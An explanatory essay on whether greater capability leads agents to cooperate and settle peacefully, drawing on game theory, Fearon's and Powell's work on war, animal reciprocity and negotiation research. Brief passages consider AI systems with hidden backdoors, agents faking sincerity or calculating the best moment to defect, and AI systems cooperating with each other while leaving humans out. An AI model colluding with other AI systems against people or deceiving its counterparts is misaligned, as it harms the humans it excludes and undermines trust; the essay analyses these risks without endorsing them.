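# Does greater capability make cooperation and peaceful settlement possible, and is cooperation a way of competing at a higher level?

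## What do the two claims say?

Cooperation means acting together so that the parties do better than if each acted alone. Economists, biologists and political scientists have long studied it, and AI researchers now do too, because the same people who trade and keep treaties also cheat one another and fight wars that leave both sides poorer. Cooperation does not imply goodwill, and it can harm others, as when two burglars share a ladder to rob a house.

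Two claims about cooperation recur in writing on advanced AI and on the history of human societies. The capability claim is that greater capability makes more cooperative and peaceful solutions available to an agent. Capability means how well the agent predicts, plans, models others and carries out its plans, whatever its goals. The competition claim, which comes from evolutionary theory, is that cooperation at one level exists because it serves competition at the level above. For example, soldiers cooperate within an army because armies fight other armies.

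A person can hold both claims. Beren (2026) argues in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*, a talk about worlds in which many AI systems compete, that competition creates cooperation because people who band together overpower people who fight alone. Beren also tentatively suggests that AI systems smarter and wiser than humans would give up the wasteful wars that humans keep fighting.

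### The games behind the claims

Arguments about both claims rely on a few small games, and the best known is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players, A and B, each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The table gives A's payoff first, then B's.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A therefore does better by defecting in both cases. B's payoffs are the same, so both defect and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had cooperated. Mutual defection is an equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies from which no party gains by changing only its own strategy. A player who switched to cooperation alone would drop from 1 to 0.

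A move from (1, 1) to (3, 3) would be a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. A move from (5, 0) to (3, 3) would raise the total from 5 to 6 but would not be a Pareto improvement, because the player who had 5 would lose and so has no reason to agree. The prisoner's dilemma is the standard example of a social dilemma, where each party gains by not cooperating, yet all do worse if none cooperates than if all do.

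Better reasoning does not help two players who play this game once and can neither bind themselves nor inspect each other. Both may see that (3, 3) beats (1, 1), but each still scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does. They can reach (3, 3) only if the game changes. A binding treaty removes the two unequal outcomes and leaves a choice between 3 each and 1 each. With repeated play, defecting today lowers a player's later payoffs. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) change the game by making the players programs that can read each other's code.

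The stag hunt, named after a passage in Rousseau, poses a different problem. Two hunters can catch a stag only if both go after it, while either can catch a hare alone. Suppose a shared stag is worth 4 to each, a hare is worth 3, and a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets 0. Each hunter does best by matching the other's choice, so both hunting the stag and both hunting hares are equilibria. Both hunters prefer the first, but doubt about each other can keep them from reaching it. A hunter who thinks his partner will go after the stag with probability *p* expects 4*p* from the stag and a certain 3 from the hare, so he should hunt the stag only if *p* is above three quarters.

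Capability helps here in a way it doesn't in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. A hunter who can predict his partner well, or talk to him convincingly, can raise *p* above the threshold, and then neither of them is tempted to cheat. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who is certain that the other will cooperate can defect and be sure of getting 5.

Both games are positive-sum: the total depends on what the players do, and some choices leave both better off. In a zero-sum situation, one party's gain is always another's loss. A poker game among friends only moves money around the table, so the players cannot find a Pareto improvement, however clever they are. Most fights are neither positive-sum nor zero-sum, because fighting destroys things. A costly conflict is a contest that leaves every party worse off than some settlement they could have reached. The capability claim is most ambitious when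 it concerns these conflicts.

### Three versions of the capability claim

The boldest version of the first claim, which has circulated for years in online discussions of superintelligence, is that sufficiently rational agents would never go to war. War wastes resources, so two sides that agreed on how a war would end could divide the stakes in that proportion and keep whatever the fighting would have destroyed. On this view, if they fight anyway, at least one of them has misjudged its prospects, and sufficiently rational agents don't make that mistake. Some defenders take "sufficiently rational" to mean ideally rational, and count the power to make binding promises as part of being rational. That assumes away one of the main explanations that political scientists give for war.

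J. Storrs Hall, a writer on AI and nanotechnology, made a broader case under the heading "Intelligence Is Good" in *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, a chapter of his 2007 book *Beyond AI*. Hall argues that lying, cheating and stealing benefit an agent only in the very short term, and that the smarter an agent is, the more likely it is to understand this and behave accordingly. He expects AI systems to have further advantages. They need not die, so they have a long future to protect and can't count on death to escape retribution. They could also keep track of far more partners than a person can.

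Hall's evidence is weaker than his reasoning. He notes that criminality falls as IQ rises, but adds that almost all career criminals are also poor, and poverty could account for some of the pattern. He also cites World Bank figures from 2006 that put wealth per head at $439,063 in high-income countries and $7,532 in low-income ones. Most of the difference is in "intangible capital", which covers education, institutions and the rule of law, and is $353,339 per head in high-income countries and $4,434 in low-income ones. These figures fit the view that trust and law go with wealth, but they don't show that intelligence produces trust.

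Hall's argument from comparative advantage is stronger. This is the economic principle that parties of very unequal ability still gain by trading. In his example, a skilled worker can make eight widgets or four "doohickeys" an hour, and his neighbour Joe can make one of either. In an eight-hour day, the skilled worker makes 64 widgets and Joe makes eight doohickeys. The skilled worker then gives Joe twelve widgets for the eight doohickeys. He ends with 52 widgets and eight doohickeys, which would have taken him eight and a half hours to make alone. Joe ends with twelve widgets, which would have taken him twelve hours. Hall concludes that AI systems far more productive than people would still benefit from trading with them.

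The arithmetic is correct, but it compares trade only with no trade. It leaves out the option of taking Joe's workshop, and for a strong enough party, the choice between trading and taking may be the one that matters. Hall partly concedes this in a passage headed "The Bad News", where he warns that gaps in ability could be much wider among AI systems than among humans and could remove the evolutionary pressure towards reciprocity. He also says that two agents with different goals will each prefer to control a given resource itself, even if both were built to seek the good of humanity.

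Allan Dafoe gives the most careful statement of the claim that greater capability makes cooperation possible, though he doubts it. Dafoe, a political scientist, was directing frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind when he spoke to the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. He coined the name "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis", using AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean an AI system better than humans at most tasks. The hypothesis is that as AI scales up to AGI, its skill at cooperating also grows, practically without limit, until such systems can solve the global coordination problems that people have failed to solve. Dafoe credits the AI researchers Paul Christiano and Carl Shulman with arguing that this skill will arrive as a by-product of general progress.

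If the two claims were true, developers could concentrate on making AI safe and faithful to its users' wishes, and leave AI systems to resolve arms races and other failures of collective action.

Dafoe's doubts start from how much humans have in common. People share a biology and much of a culture, can read one another's faces, and have goals within a fairly narrow range. Democracies can even learn about each other from their newspapers. An AI system might have goals that no counterpart would guess. It might, for example, be willing to stake everything on a coin toss that most humans would refuse. It might also be opaque, since a bargainer has little reason to let the other side examine its internals. Even an examination might not reveal how the system would behave, because it could have a backdoor, a hidden trigger that reverses its behaviour and that current methods struggle to detect.

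The milder conclusion these arguments support is that advanced AI systems will cooperate well but won't solve every problem. The stronger one is that they could be worse at cooperating with each other than humans are. Dafoe accepts that almost any path of AI development will produce some cooperative skill, since agents that can't work with others are bad at their jobs. The remaining dispute is over how much skill AI systems will develop, and whether they will develop it before they can do serious damage.

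### Four steps, and where each can fail

"More capable agents find peaceful solutions" packs several assertions into one sentence. For a capable agent to end up cooperating, four things have to be true:

1. A cooperative solution exists.
2. The agent sees it.
3. The agent can carry it out.
4. The agent wants to.

Whether a settlement acceptable to both sides exists depends mostly on their goals and relative strength. Beren gives the example of two AI systems, one that cares only about paperclips and one that cares only about staplers. They have much less to trade than two humans, who each want many things at different times. Greater capability can make new settlements possible, for instance by allowing new forms of exchange, but it can also remove existing ones. If one side becomes so strong that it can win without losing anything, there may be no settlement it prefers to winning.

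The capability claim is most plausible when it concerns seeing the solution. Two negotiators who haggle only over price can miss a bargain in which one gives way on price and the other on the delivery date. An agent that searches more widely and models the other side better will miss fewer of these bargains.

In the prisoner's dilemma, however, knowing the better outcome is not enough to reach it. Dafoe treats the game as the standard example of a commitment problem, because neither side can make a binding promise to cooperate only if the other does. A credible commitment is a promise or threat that others have reason to believe will be carried out. Some capabilities help agents make such commitments, but others get in the way, since an agent that is good at planning may also be good at faking sincerity.

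The last step is wanting to settle. An agent may see a settlement and be able to keep it, yet still prefer to fight, out of spite or because it doesn't value what the fight destroys. Capability by definition doesn't affect this step, because it measures how well an agent pursues its goals, whatever they are. Hall tries to link seeing to wanting by arguing that a smart agent notices that honesty benefits it and so becomes honest. That works as long as honesty does benefit the agent. Beren notices this gap and describes agents with enough computing power to drop rules such as "do not steal" and instead calculate the best moment to defect each time. Beren adds that the best moment might turn out to be never, but nothing in the argument guarantees this.

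GovAI's *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, a summary of a research agenda that Dafoe co-wrote, lists four capabilities that cooperation needs: understanding other agents, communicating with them, making commitments, and institutions such as norms and courts. The first two mainly help an agent see a solution, and the last two help it carry one out. Dafoe deliberately left out anything that would make an agent want to cooperate. He separates cooperative skill from a cooperative disposition, which is roughly niceness. A chatbot that is pleasant to its user has shown a disposition, but very little about whether it could strike a deal with a rival's agent. A person who sends an AI system to bargain wants a faithful delegate that presses his interests and still finds the agreement if there is one, not a system that is nice to the other side.

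### Cooperation with whom?

Whether a change is a Pareto improvement depends on which parties are counted. If two firms stop undercutting each other and raise their prices together, the change is a Pareto improvement for the firms, but not once their customers are included. Dafoe makes the same point with students who pool their answers in an exam and criminals who organise efficiently. He calls cooperative skill a dual-use capability because it is useful to both benign and harmful groups. He thinks raising it across the board is probably good on balance, but calls this a hypothesis that needs testing.

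Humanity could be one of the excluded parties. If AI systems can make deals with each other at machine speed, in terms that people cannot follow or match, they could cooperate much better with each other and leave humans out. The capability claim would then be true, and people might be worse off as a result.

### The competition claim, and how the two fit together

Peter Turchin, who uses quantitative models to study history, states the competition claim in his book *Ultrasociety*: "We cooperate to compete." In the surrounding passage, quoted in Darwinian Business' review *Cooperate To Compete*, he says that competition between groups, whether teams, coalitions or whole societies, is necessary for cooperation to evolve. His reason, given in *Is War Creative*, is that selfish traits win within a group, while competition between groups favours cooperative ones.

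The prisoner's dilemma payoffs show how both halves of that can be true. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns 0. But two cooperators earn 6 between them and two defectors earn only 2, so if pairs compete with other pairs for land or customers, the cooperators come out ahead. Which effect is stronger depends on how much of the competition is between groups and how much is within them. Biologists call selection that acts at both levels at once multilevel selection.

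A weaker form of the competition claim is that rivalry between groups is one thing that promotes cooperation within them, which few people would dispute. Turchin makes the stronger claim that cooperation requires such rivalry, so a single well-documented case of cooperation that arose without rivalry would count against it.

The capability claim concerns which agreements an agent can find and keep to, while the competition claim concerns why cooperation arose and what sustains it. Both can be true. Capable agents would then be very good at forming alliances and would use them to defeat someone, which is less comforting than the capability claim alone. Beren distinguishes between being more powerful than *anybody* and being more powerful than *everybody*. An agent that is more powerful than any other single agent still has to fear a coalition of the rest, so it has good reason to build a coalition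 of its own. Better cooperation within that coalition makes things worse for whoever is left out.

In their strongest forms, though, the two claims are in tension. If sufficiently capable agents always settle, then sufficiently capable groups also settle with each other, and the rivalry that Turchin thinks is necessary for cooperation begins to fade. If he is right, a general peace would slowly weaken the cohesion of the groups that made it. A defender of both claims could reply that a habit or institution that began as a way to compete with other groups may keep working after the rivalry ends, particularly among agents who understand what it is for.

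## If fighting wastes resources, why do rational parties fight?

Wars keep happening although they waste resources. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) called this the central puzzle about war. If both sides know that fighting will harm them, why don't they make a deal to avoid it? Fearon accepted that leaders are sometimes irrational, and that they sometimes start wars in which the harm falls on other people. He set both possibilities aside and asked whether war could still break out between parties who reason well and suffer the harm themselves, in which case better reasoning alone would not end war.

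### The range of deals that beat war

Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 100, and the winner of a war would take all of it. A would win with probability 0.6. Fighting would use up resources worth 10 to A and 15 to B, whoever wins. A can therefore expect 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 from war, and B can expect 0.4 × 100 − 15 = 25. A would rather settle than fight if it gets more than 50. B would rather settle if it gets more than 25, which leaves A less than 75. Both therefore do better than war under any split that gives A between 50 and 75. Fearon calls these splits the bargaining range.

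The range is 25 wide, the sum of the two costs, because A and B together expect 75 from a war and have 100 to share if they avoid one. If A's chance of winning rose to 0.8, the range would move up to between 70 and 95 but stay just as wide. For a prize of size 1, with *p* as A's chance of winning and *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> as the costs, the range runs from *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. In this model, greater strength gets a party better terms but doesn't give it a reason to fight.

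This undermines a common explanation of war, that states attack when they expect to gain more than they lose. Suppose A holds 40 of the 100. War is worth 50 to A, so A would rather fight than keep only 40. But war is worth only 25 to B, so B would do much better to hand over another 15 and keep 45. A's dissatisfaction explains why A demands more, but not why B would refuse. Similarly, the absence of a world government means that nobody prevents states from fighting, but it doesn't explain why they choose to fight when fighting wastes resources.

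The result depends on a few assumptions. A and B must recognise that there is one true probability of A winning, even if they don't know it. Neither may prefer an even chance of all or nothing to getting half for certain. Fearon thinks few leaders have had such a taste for risk, though he allows that Hitler may have. The parties must also be able to divide the prize finely, and each side must act as a single party. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, describes a faction that takes its country to war because victory would help it stay in office, even though the country as a whole would do better to settle.

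The model doesn't determine which split in the range A and B will choose. Both would rather settle on 60 for A than fight, but their interests over the terms are opposed, since A would rather get 74 and B would rather concede only 51.

Fearon found three things that could keep rational parties from settling within the range. Each may have private information about its own strength or resolve, and reasons to misrepresent it. They may be unable to commit to keeping a deal. Or the prize may be indivisible, an explanation he considered logically sound but less convincing.

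### Secrets, and reasons to lie about them

Now suppose A and B disagree about who would win. A believes it would win with probability 0.8, so it expects 70 from war and won't accept less. B believes A's chance is only 0.5, so it expects 0.5 × 100 − 15 = 35 from war and will concede at most 65. No split satisfies both, although the true range might still be 50 to 75. Their estimates differ by 0.3, or 30 units of the prize, while the costs of war total only 25. A smaller disagreement, such as 0.2, would have left some acceptable splits.

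Perfectly rational parties can't hold such different beliefs for no reason. Fearon relies on game theorist John Harsanyi's principle that two rational agents with the same information should reach the same estimate. If A and B differ, each must know something the other doesn't. They would also realise this and doubt their own estimates. If they pooled what they knew, they would agree on the odds and find the range again. A complete explanation must therefore include what stops them from sharing this information.

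Rational parties can fight even when they agree about their relative strength. Suppose that in the first example both know that A's chance of winning is 0.6, but A doesn't know whether war would cost B 5 or 25, which are equally likely. B would concede up to 65 if its cost is 5, and up to 85 if its cost is 25. If A can make only one take-it-or-leave-it demand, it can ask for 65 and be sure of getting it, or ask for 85 with an even chance of getting it and an even chance of a war worth 50 to A. Demanding 85 is worth 67.5 on average, so A does that and accepts a 50% risk of war.

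B cannot avert this by announcing its costs. A makes the smaller demand if it believes that B's cost is 5, so B will claim a cost of 5 whether or not this is true. A therefore learns nothing from the claim and demands 85 anyway. Fearon proved that in games of this type, unless A picks its demands at random, it makes the same demand whatever B announces, and the risk of war is the same as if B had stayed silent.

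Something similar happened in July 1914, after German leaders had secretly backed Austria's plans to crush Serbia. On 18 July, the German foreign secretary predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Three days later, the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate threats or military action against Serbia. The warning was sincere, but Russia would have given the same warning if it had been bluffing. The German chancellor, meanwhile, didn't want Germany to look like the aggressor, so he avoided asking Britain directly what it would do. Partly as a result, Fearon suggests, the British foreign secretary may not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July.

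Some signals are more convincing than words because a bluffing party would be reluctant to send them. States send such signals when they mobilise troops, station them abroad, sign alliances or stake a leader's reputation at home. These signals often work because they raise the risk of war, which a determined state fears less than a bluffing one. A state may even fight a war it expects to lose in order to show future opponents that it is hard to subdue, as Fearon says of the Finns and the Chechens.

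Parties also have reasons to hide their strength. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. It was willing to compromise, and might have got better terms if Russia had known the truth. But Russia had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work.

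A is gambling when it demands 85, so two identical crises can end differently without anyone making a mistake. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular crisis led to war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. Fearon himself conceded that all rivals have secrets and no world government above them, so neither fact can explain why one dispute ends in war and another doesn't.

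Secrets are also a poor explanation for wars that go on for years. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 lasted at least ten, according to figures Powell cites. After a few years of fighting, each side usually knows a good deal about the other's tactics, resources and resolve. Powell also points to the 1930s, when better information brought Britain closer to war. Britain made concessions to Hitler while it was unsure what would satisfy him, and went to war after it became more confident that nothing it was willing to give would be enough.

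### Deals that both sides want and neither can trust

Commitment problems can cause war even when the parties have no secrets. Suppose A and B have a prize of 100 to divide in each of two periods. War would again use up resources worth 10 to A and 15 to B, and the winner of a war now would get both prizes. Both sides know that A would win with probability 0.8 now but only 0.2 later.

| | A expects | B expects |
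|---|---|---|
| War now, for both prizes | 0.8 × 200 − 10 = 150 | 0.2 × 200 − 15 = 25 |
| War later, for the second prize | 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10 | 0.8 × 100 − 15 = 65 |

To keep the peace, B must offer A at least 150 over the two periods. B can give A the whole first prize of 100. But in the second period B can expect 65 from fighting, so it will never leave A more than 35. B can credibly offer at most 100 + 35 = 135, so A attacks.

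Both sides would have preferred a split that gave A 160 in total and B 40, which would leave A 10 better off than war and B 15 better off. But A would have to receive 60 of the second prize, leaving B with 40 when it could then expect 65 by fighting. B might sincerely promise the 60 today, but it would have no reason to hand it over when the time came, and A can foresee this.

Powell's general condition for this kind of breakdown is that the rising side's expected return from fighting grows by more than the war would destroy. In the example, B's return grows by 40, from 25 to 65, while war destroys only 25. If A's chance of winning fell only to 0.4, B could credibly leave A as much as 155, and A would have no need to attack. Large, rapid shifts in power are therefore much more dangerous than small ones.

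Fearon emphasises that the declining state, A, attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once B is stronger, not because it expects B to attack later. German leaders in 1914 had this worry about the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but once it was stronger, it would have been tempted to pursue a more aggressive policy, and Austria would have had to put up with it. Fearon thinks this fear made Germany more willing to risk war, but he doesn't think it caused the war by itself.

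An advantage to striking first has a similar effect. With the original prize of 100, suppose A would win with probability 0.75 if it attacked first but only 0.45 if B did. A now needs at least 65 to refrain from attacking, and B will concede at most 60. Fearon compares the parties to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than duel, but would shoot the other in the back if they could. Repeated play doesn't help, because a gunslinger who has been killed can't retaliate in the next round. Powell argues that this is also a problem of shifting power, since a party that pauses to negotiate gives its rival the advantage of striking first.

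Rational parties may fight over something that is itself a source of power. In 1939, Stalin wanted some small Finnish islands that he thought he needed to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the Winter War followed. Fearon thinks the dispute may have led to a war that both sides clearly wanted to avoid.

Keeping the peace can also cost money every year, which the simple model leaves out. If A must spend heavily on weapons each year to keep B from attacking, a single war that removes the threat may use fewer resources. Powell cites a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried about the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely and wondered whether duty to future generations might require starting a war at the best available moment. The United States never did so.

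All of these examples assume that fighting settles the dispute. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object that the theory doesn't explain how fighting resolves the commitment problem. If a war leaves both sides able to fight again, they must trust each other's promises in order to end it, and it isn't obvious why they could do that if they couldn't before the war.

### Prizes that nobody can divide

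Some prizes, such as a throne or a holy site, seem impossible to share. If the prize of 100 in the first example were indivisible, a settlement would give one party everything and the other nothing. Either party would rather fight than get nothing, because war is worth 50 to A and 25 to B.

The parties can still get around this. A could take the prize and pay B something between 25 and 50. States have often paid for territory, as the United States did for Louisiana and Alaska, and in 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. The parties could also draw lots. If the lottery gives A the prize with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, each has the same chance of winning as in a war but avoids the costs, so A expects 60 instead of 50 and B expects 40 instead of 25. Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts among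 families. Fearon concluded that when leaders treat an issue as indivisible, the cause is usually domestic politics or convention. For example, France and Prussia went to war in 1870 over the Spanish throne, which could in principle have alternated between the candidates, but nobody at home would have accepted that.

Whether A accepts a draw depends on the odds. A fair coin would give A 50 on average, the same as it expects from war, and a stronger A would refuse it. *Resolving Conflict by a Random Device* reports this pattern in a model and a laboratory experiment. The offer of a coin flip prevented some conflicts between parties of similar strength, but a much stronger party preferred to fight.

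Powell used the lottery to argue that indivisibility isn't a separate cause of war. A draw wastes nothing and a war wastes resources, so both sides always prefer a draw to a war with the same odds, even when the prize can't be divided. But if A loses the draw, it has nothing, and a war is still worth 50 to it. Powell compares this to arbitration, which saves both parties the expense of a trial only if the loser can't ignore the ruling and go to court anyway. On his account, there are two rationalist explanations for war, private information and commitment problems.

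People sometimes accept losing a coin flip even when nothing binds them to the result. In *Commitment Problems in Conflict Resolution* (Kimbrough, Rubin and colleagues, 2013), 198 students competed in pairs for an indivisible prize of 100 "francs", worth one dollar. A coin flip provisionally awarded the prize, but either player could reject the result. If either did, both spent money in a contest in which each player's chance of winning equaled their share of the total spending. A player who cares only about money should always reject a lost flip, because they can expect to gain 25 francs from the contest. But pairs avoided the contest 54% of the time when the flip was automatic, and 41% of the time when it took place only if both players chose it. When each player had to pay 5 francs for the flip, pairs avoided the contest only 20% of the time, mainly because few pairs paid. Among the pairs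 that paid, both players accepted the result 76% of the time.

This is good evidence that the theory is too pessimistic about people, but it doesn't transfer easily to wars. Each pair played 30 rounds together, so a player who accepted a loss could hope the other would do the same in the next round, but a country that gives up a holy site may never get another draw.

### Which causes could greater capability remove?

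Greater capability would help most with misjudgement. Leaders may believe their own propaganda, or analysts with the same evidence may reach different conclusions because war is complicated. Fearon excluded these errors from his theory, but he suspected that they might matter more than secret information in disputes about relative strength. A rational leader whose opponent refuses to back down should conclude that the opponent may be stronger than expected. Fearon knew of no clear case in the diplomatic record where a leader had reasoned this way, although leaders often revised their views of an opponent's *resolve*. If he is right, some wars happened because leaders weren't rational enough, and more capable agents might have avoided them. Capable agents might also be better at devising settlements that use side payments, linked issues or lotteries.

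Secrets are harder to classify. If A could work out B's true costs, it would demand 65 from a determined B and get it without a war. But a more capable B would be better at looking determined when it wasn't, so if both sides improve equally, the uncertainty may remain. B needs a way to prove its costs, sometimes without exposing its weaknesses. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, by DiGiovanni and Clifton, studies computer agents that can inspect each other and make such disclosures conditional.

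In the two-period example, A and B have no secrets and make no mistakes, so a more intelligent A with the same goals would still attack. To avoid the war, they would have to change the situation. A third party could enforce the 160–40 split, or B could give up some of its future strength. European powers sometimes did the latter in a practice called compensation, in which a state that had gained territory let its rivals make matching gains so they had less reason to attack it.

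Capable agents might also be able to bind themselves in ways that states can't. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni consider this possibility in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (2022), but argue that highly capable AI systems might still fight wars that are wasteful by their own standards. Clifton and colleagues suggest that two such systems could jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. B's promise of 60 would then be credible, because B would no longer decide whether to keep it. The same ability would also let A and B each commit to demands that the other can't accept.

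## Which cooperative solutions take more thought to find and keep to?

People keep many promises that no court would enforce, because they expect to deal with the same person again. This expectation can partly replace a binding treaty, but only for agents that can look ahead, remember what happened and recognise whom they are dealing with.

### Looking beyond one round

In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent that considers only one round defects because 5 is more than 3. Now suppose the agent plays three rounds with a partner who uses a strategy called grim trigger, cooperating until the agent defects and then defecting in every later round. The agent earns 3 + 3 + 3 = 9 if it cooperates in every round, but only 5 + 1 + 1 = 7 if it defects in every round.

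An agent that thinks a little further will notice that it does better by cooperating twice and defecting in the last round, for 3 + 3 + 5 = 11. That plan depends on knowing which round is last. In many relationships nobody knows, so game theorists model them as games that could always go on for another round.

In such a game, let δ be the weight an agent puts on the next round compared with the current one. If δ is 0.8, then 10 points in the next round count for as much as 8 points now. Let T be the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, R the payoff for mutual cooperation and P the payoff for mutual defection. Against a grim-trigger partner, the agent compares two sums:

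- Always cooperating: R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ)
- Defecting from now on: T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP / (1 − δ)

Multiplying both sums by 1 − δ shows that cooperating is at least as good when R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, which rearranges to:

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

With these payoffs, δ must be at least (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5. An agent that defects gains 2 points once and loses 2 points in every later round. When δ is 0.5, all the later rounds together count as much as the current one, so the gain and the loss cancel out.

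The weight δ combines patience with the chance of meeting again. An agent that values the next round at 90% of the current one, but has only an even chance of meeting its partner again, has a δ of 0.45 and should defect. A bigger payoff for defecting also raises the δ needed for cooperation. If that payoff were 50 instead of 5, δ would have to be at least 47/49, or about 0.96. This limits Hall's argument that smart agents will see that cheating is against their interests, because an agent that sees far ahead can still gain more from one betrayal than it would lose in future cooperation.

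Patience makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. If each player expects the other to defect in every round, neither gains by cooperating alone, however patient they are. According to *Cooperation under Incomplete Information on the Discount Factors* (2014), if the players are unsure how patient the other is, whether they can cooperate depends on what each believes about the other's patience and about the other's beliefs.

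### Memory and mistakes

A player that uses grim trigger must recognise its partner and remember whether that partner has ever defected. It must also avoid mistakes. If each player defects by accident one time in twenty, the two have only about a 36% chance of getting through ten rounds without an accident, and a single accident ends cooperation permanently.

Tit-for-tat is a milder strategy that starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's previous move. It needs only one round of memory, and a player who has defected can win back the partner's cooperation. But if one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, they then take turns defecting, and each earns 5 and 0 alternately, an average of 2.5 a round instead of 3. A player who sometimes lets a defection pass can end this cycle, but a partner who notices can defect now and then and call it an accident, so it is valuable, though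 difficult, to tell accidents from deliberate defections.

Cooperation also requires more patience when punishment is milder. Against tit-for-tat, an agent can defect in one round, accept 0 in the next to restore cooperation, then defect again. This earns 5 every other round, and steady cooperation matches or beats it only if δ is at least two thirds.

### Why reciprocity is rare among animals

Many animals cooperate, but few seem to take turns helping each other at some disadvantage to themselves. Stevens and Hauser (2004), in *Why be nice?*, concluded that this kind of reciprocity is rare or even absent among unrelated animals, although it is common among humans. Most animal cooperation either benefits the helper immediately, as when predators hunt together, or benefits relatives who share the helper's genes, so the animals don't need to keep track of who has helped them.

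Stevens and Hauser argue that animals' mental limits, starting with impatience, make it hard for them to cooperate. In the experiments they cite, food loses half its value to a pigeon if it arrives about a second and a half late, and to a rat if it arrives about six seconds late. For people offered money, which isn't strictly comparable to food, the delay is about six years.

One experiment tested the effect of impatience directly. Blue jays played a repeated prisoner's dilemma for food pellets against a partner that either always defected or played tit-for-tat. In some games the food arrived after each round, and in others it piled up in a transparent tube over several rounds, which made a quick reward less attractive. The jays cooperated consistently only when both the food piled up and the partner played tit-for-tat. This is good evidence that impatience was one of the obstacles. It doesn't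 show that jays would start reciprocating on their own, because the researchers made the partner reciprocate.

Counting is another difficulty. Animals can count precisely up to about four, but beyond that they estimate. A rat that has to press a key 24 times for food often presses it between 20 and 30 times. An animal with such a rough sense of number could easily miss that a partner was returning a little less than it received.

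Keeping track of several partners also strains memory, even for humans. In an experiment by Milinski and Wedekind, which Stevens and Hauser describe, some people played a memory game between rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Players without this distraction tended to repeat a move that had scored well and change one that had scored badly. The distracted players switched to a forgiving version of tit-for-tat but did no better or worse overall, so although cooperation needs some memory, more doesn't always help.

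*Coevolution of cooperation, causal cognition and mindreading* (2010) attributes the rarity of reciprocity to the difficulty of detecting intentions, especially when deceit is advantageous. On that view, an animal could be patient and good at counting but still fail to reciprocate because it couldn't tell a cooperator from a pretender. *The psychology of reciprocal altruism* (Stevens and Duque, 2016) adds that different forms of reciprocity need different mental abilities, so there may be no single set of abilities that every reciprocating animal must have.

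### Does intelligence evolve to help animals cooperate?

If reciprocity needs these abilities, animals that gain from it might evolve greater intelligence. McNally, Brown and Jackson tested this idea in *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence* (2012), using simulated populations of 50 players. Each player was a small artificial neural network, a program made of linked units, and its intelligence was measured by the number of units. A network with none of these units could only cooperate every time or defect every time. Extra units let it respond to earlier payoffs and build up a memory, but each one reduced its chance of reproducing. The researchers ran the simulation ten times for each of two games, with 50,000 generations per run.

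Intelligence was most useful in the prisoner's dilemma when cooperation was rare but rising. Networks that could respond to their partners directed more of their cooperation towards other cooperators, which increased the benefits of both cooperation and intelligence. This supports the idea that cooperative dilemmas can favour the evolution of intelligence.

But more intelligent populations didn't cooperate more on average. In the prisoner's dilemma they cooperated somewhat less, with a rank correlation of −0.23 between intelligence and cooperation. In the snowdrift game, a player does better to cooperate if the other won't, like a driver who would rather clear a blocked road alone than stay stuck. The correlation there was negligible, at 0.009. In both games, more intelligent populations reached greater extremes, including higher peaks of cooperation.

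Cooperation rose and fell in cycles. Once it was common, networks that cooperated unconditionally could spread, and they were easy prey for simple defectors and for "false cooperators", which cooperated at first and then switched to defection. The correlations are evidence against the assumption that a population's cooperation rises steadily with its intelligence. They come from whole populations as they evolved, so they don't show that adding units to a particular player would make it less cooperative.

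Species with little intelligence can also cooperate. McNally and colleagues note that the most cooperative species seem to have either limited cognition, like microbes and ants, or exceptional intelligence, like humans. Close relatives can evolve to help each other unconditionally, so they don't need to work out who deserves help.

### Trading across issues

Bargaining over several issues requires less patience than a repeated game but more knowledge of the other party. Suppose A and B are dividing X and Y. A values X at 80 and Y at 20, while B values X at 30 and Y at 70. If they split both equally, A gets 40 + 10 = 50 and B gets 15 + 35 = 50. If A takes all of X and B takes all of Y, A gets 80 and B gets 70. This trade is a large Pareto improvement over the equal split, and self-interest is enough for both parties to want it.

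A can easily miss this trade. If A assumes that B has the same priorities, giving B only Y looks like offering 20 out of 100, which A would expect B to refuse. Splitting everything equally then seems to be the best A can hope for. Researchers call this mistaken assumption that a bargain is zero-sum the fixed-pie error.

Thompson and Hastie (1990), in *Social perception in negotiation*, found in two studies that most negotiators began with this assumption. Those who corrected it mostly did so within the first few minutes, and those who learned early earned more than those who learned late. This supports the capability claim in one respect, because negotiators who better understood the other party's interests tended to reach better agreements.

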